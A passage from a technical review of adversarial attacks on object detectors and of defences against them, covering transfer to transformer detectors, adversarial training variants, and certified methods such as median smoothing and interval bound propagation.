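| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The noise column shows that noise alone caused more than half as large a drop on the larger Grounding DINO as the two-surrogate attack did. Other small drops, such as DINO's 3.8 percent under CAA in the other benchmark, might likewise have little to do with the pattern of the perturbation.

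mAP fell most on small objects. With two surrogates, the COCO mAP of the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN fell by 27.2 percent on small objects and 13.5 percent on large ones. Part of this gap may come from measuring relative drops, because detectors already score lower on small objects.

The same attacks had very different effects in the two evaluations. When Faster R-CNN was both the target and one of the surrogates, CAA at a nominal ε of 10 reduced mAP@50 by 89.0 percent in Winter and colleagues' tests and by 16.7 percent in Nguyen and colleagues'. One reason is that CAA's largest change to an image averaged 43.5 levels in the first study, while the second capped changes at 10. But EBAD's results also differed, with drops of 64 and 23 percent, even though it stayed within 10 levels in both studies. The datasets may explain some of this gap, since relabelling one object lowers mAP less in a COCO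 image, which contains about seven objects on average.

### Whether transformers resist transfer

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO. DINO had the smallest drop in every column of their results, but it differs from the other models in several ways besides using transformers.

No attack in the benchmark used DINO or any other detection transformer as a surrogate. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain DINO's robustness, and note that most attack code depends on older versions of MMDetection that don't include such models. DINO also had a much larger backbone than Mask R-CNN and the highest clean score. Among the five detectors that were not surrogates for CAA, the three with the highest clean scores lost the least, and one of them, YOLOX, is a convolutional network.

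Transformers on their own gave little protection against OSFD. DETR has a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, and Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone with conventional output layers. Both lost more than 85 percent of their mAP@50 when attacked with OSFD computed on YOLOv3. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DETR lost about twice as much as RTMDet-X, a more recent convolutional detector.

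Backbone size may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues ran the two-surrogate attack on GLIP with two sizes of Swin backbone. The smaller version lost 7.1 percent and the larger one 4.3 percent. Random noise also did less damage to the larger version, which suggests that it is less sensitive to pixel changes in general.

A more similar surrogate also makes DINO easier to attack. Switching OSFD's surrogate from YOLOv3 to the Swin-based Mask R-CNN raised DINO's mAP loss from 27.3 to 40.2 percent, leaving an mAP@50 of about 54. Newer attacks that use another detection transformer as the surrogate reduce mAP further. In transfer tests by Jayasundara and colleagues, perturbations computed on DETR could remove most of the mAP of a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. White-box attacks reduce even the Swin-L version's mAP to almost zero.

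The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that perturbations from older convolutional detectors transfer poorly to a large DINO. To separate the possible causes, an evaluator could compute OSFD perturbations on a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and test them on versions of DINO with small and large Swin backbones. If the drop in mAP shrank only as the backbone grew, size would be the better explanation.

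## How defences change the curve

A defence should make mAP under attack fall more slowly as the budget grows. It may lower clean mAP, which moves the start of the curve down, and it may fail against attacks or budgets not used in its training. Most work on defending detectors relies on adversarial training, but LipSSD is built to be less sensitive to pixel changes.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

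Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimise over θ [ maximise over δ L(x + δ, θ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In adversarial training, the inner problem is to attack the current detector, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update changes the weights, so training has to compute new perturbations every time. With ten PGD steps per image, one update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

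Zhang and Wang limited computation by taking a single signed step for each loss, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. They trained SSD only on the attacked images. The table gives mAP@50 on VOC at the same budget for their standard detector and for detectors trained with four ways of choosing the attack.

| Training attack | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
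| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the first two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on the stronger attack for each image gave a lowest score of 28.5, compared with 21.8 for the next best method. It also protected the detector against DAG and RAP, which it had not seen in training, but lowered clean mAP@50 by 24 points.

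Zhang and Wang also attacked the detectors with 20 PGD steps at budgets from 2 to 10 levels. The standard SSD's mAP@50 fell from about 72 with no attack to about 4 at a budget of 2, while the adversarially trained detectors declined gradually. The detector trained on the classification attack fell from 46.7 to 21.8 at a budget of 8. If mAP falls linearly between these points, this detector and the standard one score the same at a budget of roughly 0.8 levels, so the standard detector is probably better only against very small perturbations.

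On COCO, the same training lowered SSD's clean mAP@50 from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised its score under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5. An adversarially trained YOLOv3 fell only from 24.0 on clean images to 21.5 under RAP. A stronger attack would probably have lowered the score much further, because RAP was by far the weakest attack on the trained detectors in the VOC tests.

### Balancing objects and classes

When the training attack targets the total loss, it can have little effect on objects matched to few default boxes. Suppose an image has 18 default boxes matched to chairs and two matched to a dog. If the loss is averaged over boxes, the dog contributes a tenth of it, so the perturbation mostly disrupts the chairs and the detector gets little training against attacks on dogs.

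Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, averaged within each class first:

L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j [ min(classification loss of box j, 6) + min(localisation loss of box j, 6) ]

C is the number of classes in the image and n_c is the number of boxes matched to class c. The dog now contributes half of the loss. The cap of 6 stops one badly disrupted box from dominating the loss. A classification loss of 6 means that the true class has a probability of 0.25 percent, and lowering that probability further does not increase the capped loss.

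To save time, they used each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and trained on each batch four times in a row. They compared this class-wise training with an object-wise version, which caps the losses but does not average by class, and with their own fast implementation of Zhang and Wang's method. The table gives mAP@50 for SSD under ten-step PGD at a budget of 8 levels.

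| Dataset and training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VOC, Zhang and Wang's method | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC, object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC, class-wise | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO, standard | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO, Zhang and Wang's method | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
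| COCO, object-wise | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| COCO, class-wise | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, class-wise training recovered about 5 points of clean mAP@50 but added less than 2 points under attack. Chen and colleagues note that most VOC images contain few classes, which leaves little to balance. On COCO, scores under attack rose by 1 to 2 points and the clean score did not improve.

Class-wise training did not make the classes equally robust. Under the class-wise attack on VOC, the detector's AP was 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows. The object-wise detector did slightly better on cows, at 5.8.

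The high scores that Chen and colleagues report under DAG are poor evidence of robustness. The detector trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 48.6 mAP under DAG and 46.6 on clean images. A working white-box attack should not raise mAP, and this version of DAG was weak even on the undefended SSD, which still scored 29.1.

### Why clean accuracy falls

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* attributes the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. In an adversarially trained SSD, a few training steps on a batch of clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most attacked ones. Training on attacked images likewise raised the loss on most clean images, and by a larger amount.

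The paper also compares the two gradients with respect to the weights, using

R = (g_clean · g_attacked) / |g_attacked|²

If the gradients are unrelated, R is close to zero. With gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), R is −0.5, and a small step that lowers the loss on one image raises it on the other. Some values in the detector's first few layers were negative.

The proposed remedy, RobustDet, processes clean and attacked images with different weights. Each of its modified convolutional layers has several sets of weights, and a small network called the discriminator calculates from the image how much of each set to use. An additional loss term trains the detector's features to contain enough information to reconstruct the clean image. According to the paper, RobustDet matches the standard SSD on clean images and resists attacks better than a detector trained with Zhang and Wang's method.

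Winter and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the discriminator works mainly against strong perturbations and less well against weak ones, so it may help least at small attack budgets, where mAP begins to fall. *Adversarial Intensity Awareness for Robust Object Detection* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also deals with attack strength. Lébé and colleagues list it among the studies that test defences on SSD and VOC.

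Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the training images, may cause part of the drop in clean mAP after adversarial training. The adversarially trained SSD that Lébé and colleagues compared with SLipSSD did not use it and had a clean mAP@50 of 64.1. A version that kept it, as Zhang and Wang's detector did, scored 46.6 and was less robust to all six attacks. The optimiser seems to have changed too, so batch normalisation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the conflict between clean and attacked images cannot account for all of the roughly 30 points lost in earlier work.

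The test budget in this experiment was five times the training budget. Under the strongest attack, the version without batch normalisation kept about a quarter of its clean score, while the standard SSD kept almost nothing. Adversarial training can therefore help at budgets well above the one used in training, although the detector has lost much of its accuracy by then.

### Starting from a robust backbone

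Detectors usually start from a backbone already trained to classify images, so adversarial training can begin before the detector exists. Winter and colleagues report that *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2025) showed that starting from a backbone trained on attacked images makes the detector much more robust without any change to its design.

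The result fits the evidence that a detector's robustness depends heavily on the features its classification and localisation layers share. If the backbone's features change little under attack, both sets of layers receive better inputs. Several detectors can also reuse one robust backbone. But the later detection training changes the backbone's weights, so an evaluator should measure the finished detector rather than rely on the backbone's robustness as a classifier.

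### Fine-tuning on images from existing attacks

Winter and colleagues tested a simpler form of adversarial training, in which the attacked images stay fixed while the detector's weights change. They used existing attacks to perturb the VOC 2007 training images, then fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on them for 50 epochs. The table gives mAP@50. The numbers after EBAD and CAA are their ε settings, which limit the total change for EBAD but the change per step for CAA.

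| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD 10 | EBAD 30 | EBAD 50 | CAA 30 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 32.7 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 36.9 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 |

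The EBAD columns form a short curve of score against attack budget. Training at 10 levels protected the detector against attacks at 10 levels, but its score fell by 31 points when the attack budget rose from 10 to 50. Training at 50 levels made the curve almost flat and raised the score against CAA from 38.1 to 66.8, but lowered clean mAP@50 by 6.7 points.

This trade-off was much smaller on Faster R-CNN. Moving from EBAD 10 to EBAD 50 lowered its clean score from 76.7 to 74.9 and raised its score against CAA from 67.5 to only 68.6. Training at EBAD 10 had already provided most of the protection against CAA.

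Robustness did not carry over equally between attacks. YOLOv3 fine-tuned on EBAD 50 scored only 49.4 against OSFD, and the version fine-tuned on OSFD scored 53.5 against EBAD 50. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD 50 images raised the score against EBAD 50 to 64.8 and lowered the score on clean images by only 0.5 points. On Faster R-CNN, the same mixture raised the score against EBAD 50 from 51.5 to 62.1. Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit to the attacks' different goals, since EBAD changes labels while OSFD causes errors of every kind.

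Mixing clean images into the training set recovered little accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images contained CAA perturbations, the clean score was 2 points higher than with a fully attacked set, but the score against OSFD was 30 points lower. The loss was smaller for detectors trained on OSFD images, which scored 64.1 points against OSFD when a quarter of the training images were attacked and 69.1 when all of them were.

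All of these scores probably overestimate the detectors' robustness, because the test perturbations may not target the fine-tuned weights. Winter and colleagues say they used the same attacks as in their earlier benchmark, but not whether they recomputed them for each fine-tuned detector. Several results suggest that they did not. Fine-tuning on clean images left the clean score at 75.8 but raised the score against EBAD 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the fine-tuning and test images, but it could also be that perturbations computed on the old weights work less well on the new ones. OSFD, which transfers well between detectors, hardly weakened, which fits the second explanation.

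The detector fine-tuned on EBAD 50 scored higher under EBAD 10 (70.0) than on clean images (68.7), perhaps because it had trained only on perturbed images. But a successful attack on its new weights would have lowered the score. Rerunning each attack on each fine-tuned detector would show how much of the improvement remains against an attacker who has the new weights.

### Certified detection by median smoothing

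A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation within a stated budget, including those from future attacks. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) introduced one for detectors. According to Winter and colleagues, it was the first certified defence against L2 attacks that works with any detector and needs no training.

The method, median smoothing, treats each part of the output as a number to estimate, such as the position of a box's left edge. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the median of the results. A perturbation that is small compared with σ barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it can't move the median far. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, the new median stays between two percentiles of the results on the original image:

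lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Median smoothing runs the detector on many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, then takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an attack with budget ε can only move that median between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the noisy predictions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. For example, if 31 percent of the noisy copies put the left edge of a car at or below pixel 96, and 69 percent put it at or below pixel 103, no perturbation within the budget can move the median edge outside that range. The guarantee also covers the classes.

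Lébé and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each smoothed detection. The method needs this many runs because it estimates percentiles from samples, and the percentiles for large budgets depend on rare results. When ε is half of σ, about 617 of the 2,000 results lie below the lower percentile. When ε is three times σ, fewer than three do, which is too few for a reliable estimate. At 40 images per second, 2,000 runs take 50 seconds, far too slow for a moving car.

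The certified budgets are also small. The noise changes every pixel value by about σ, while ε limits the perturbation's total size over the image. With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels. Setting ε equal to σ certifies an L2 budget of 0.25, which is a root-mean-square change of only 0.04 levels on a 1024 by 1024 image. An L∞ budget of 8 levels allows an L2 norm more than 200 times as large.

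### Lower and upper bounds

A certificate limits how far an attack can move a box, so an evaluator can calculate a lower bound on mAP by assuming the worst case. Suppose the smoothed detector places a box exactly on a 100-by-100-pixel object, and the certificate limits each edge's movement to 10 pixels. The worst case is an 80-by-80-pixel box inside the object, with an IoU of 0.64, so the detection stays correct at a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by 20 pixels, the IoU could fall to 0.36. The evaluator then has to count the object as missed, even if no known attack moves the box that far.

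Repeating this for every object and allowing for every possible false box gives a certified mAP, which is a lower bound on the worst-case mAP. The mAP measured under an attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might lower it further. If a detector has a certified mAP of 15 and an attacked mAP of 40 at the same budget, its worst-case mAP lies between 15 and 40. Stronger attacks and tighter proofs can narrow this range.

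The certified score and the score under attack must come from the same detector and use the same norm. A certificate for a smoothed detector does not apply to the original detector, so the attack must also target the smoothed one. Perturbations computed on older weights still give a valid upper bound on the worst-case mAP, but that bound may be far above the true value.

Winter and colleagues also describe two certified defences against patches. DetectorGuard uses a robust image classifier to search for objects the detector may have missed, and ObjectSeeker covers parts of the image to remove the patch without knowing where it is. Their guarantees apply only to patches, so they do not bound mAP under small changes across the whole image.

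### Certified runway detection

Some certificates calculate the range of possible outputs directly instead of using random noise. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 example by Nirala and Sarkar, *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, which applies interval bound propagation to a runway detector based on YOLOv2. This technique replaces each pixel value with the interval that an L∞ budget allows, then calculates the resulting intervals layer by layer through to the output.

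The intervals can become much wider than the true range. If two pixels have values of 120 and 100 and each can change by 2 levels, their difference lies between 16 and 24. If two units in the network both compute this difference and a third subtracts one from the other, the third unit's output is always zero, but interval bound propagation treats its two inputs as independent and gives a range from −8 to 8. Such overestimates can accumulate over many layers, which is why Nirala and Sarkar trained the detector with the interval bounds as well as using them to certify it.

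Their detector looks for runways in 128-by-128-pixel crops of LARD images. These crops have one sixty-fourth as many pixels as the LARD images on which Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD, and making them requires knowing roughly where the runway is. Another 2025 study, *VerifIoU* by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, calculates the lowest IoU that a perturbation can cause, but only for detectors that find a single object. Lébé and colleagues conclude that neither approach yet works for large detectors and datasets, and LipSSD also has no certificate.
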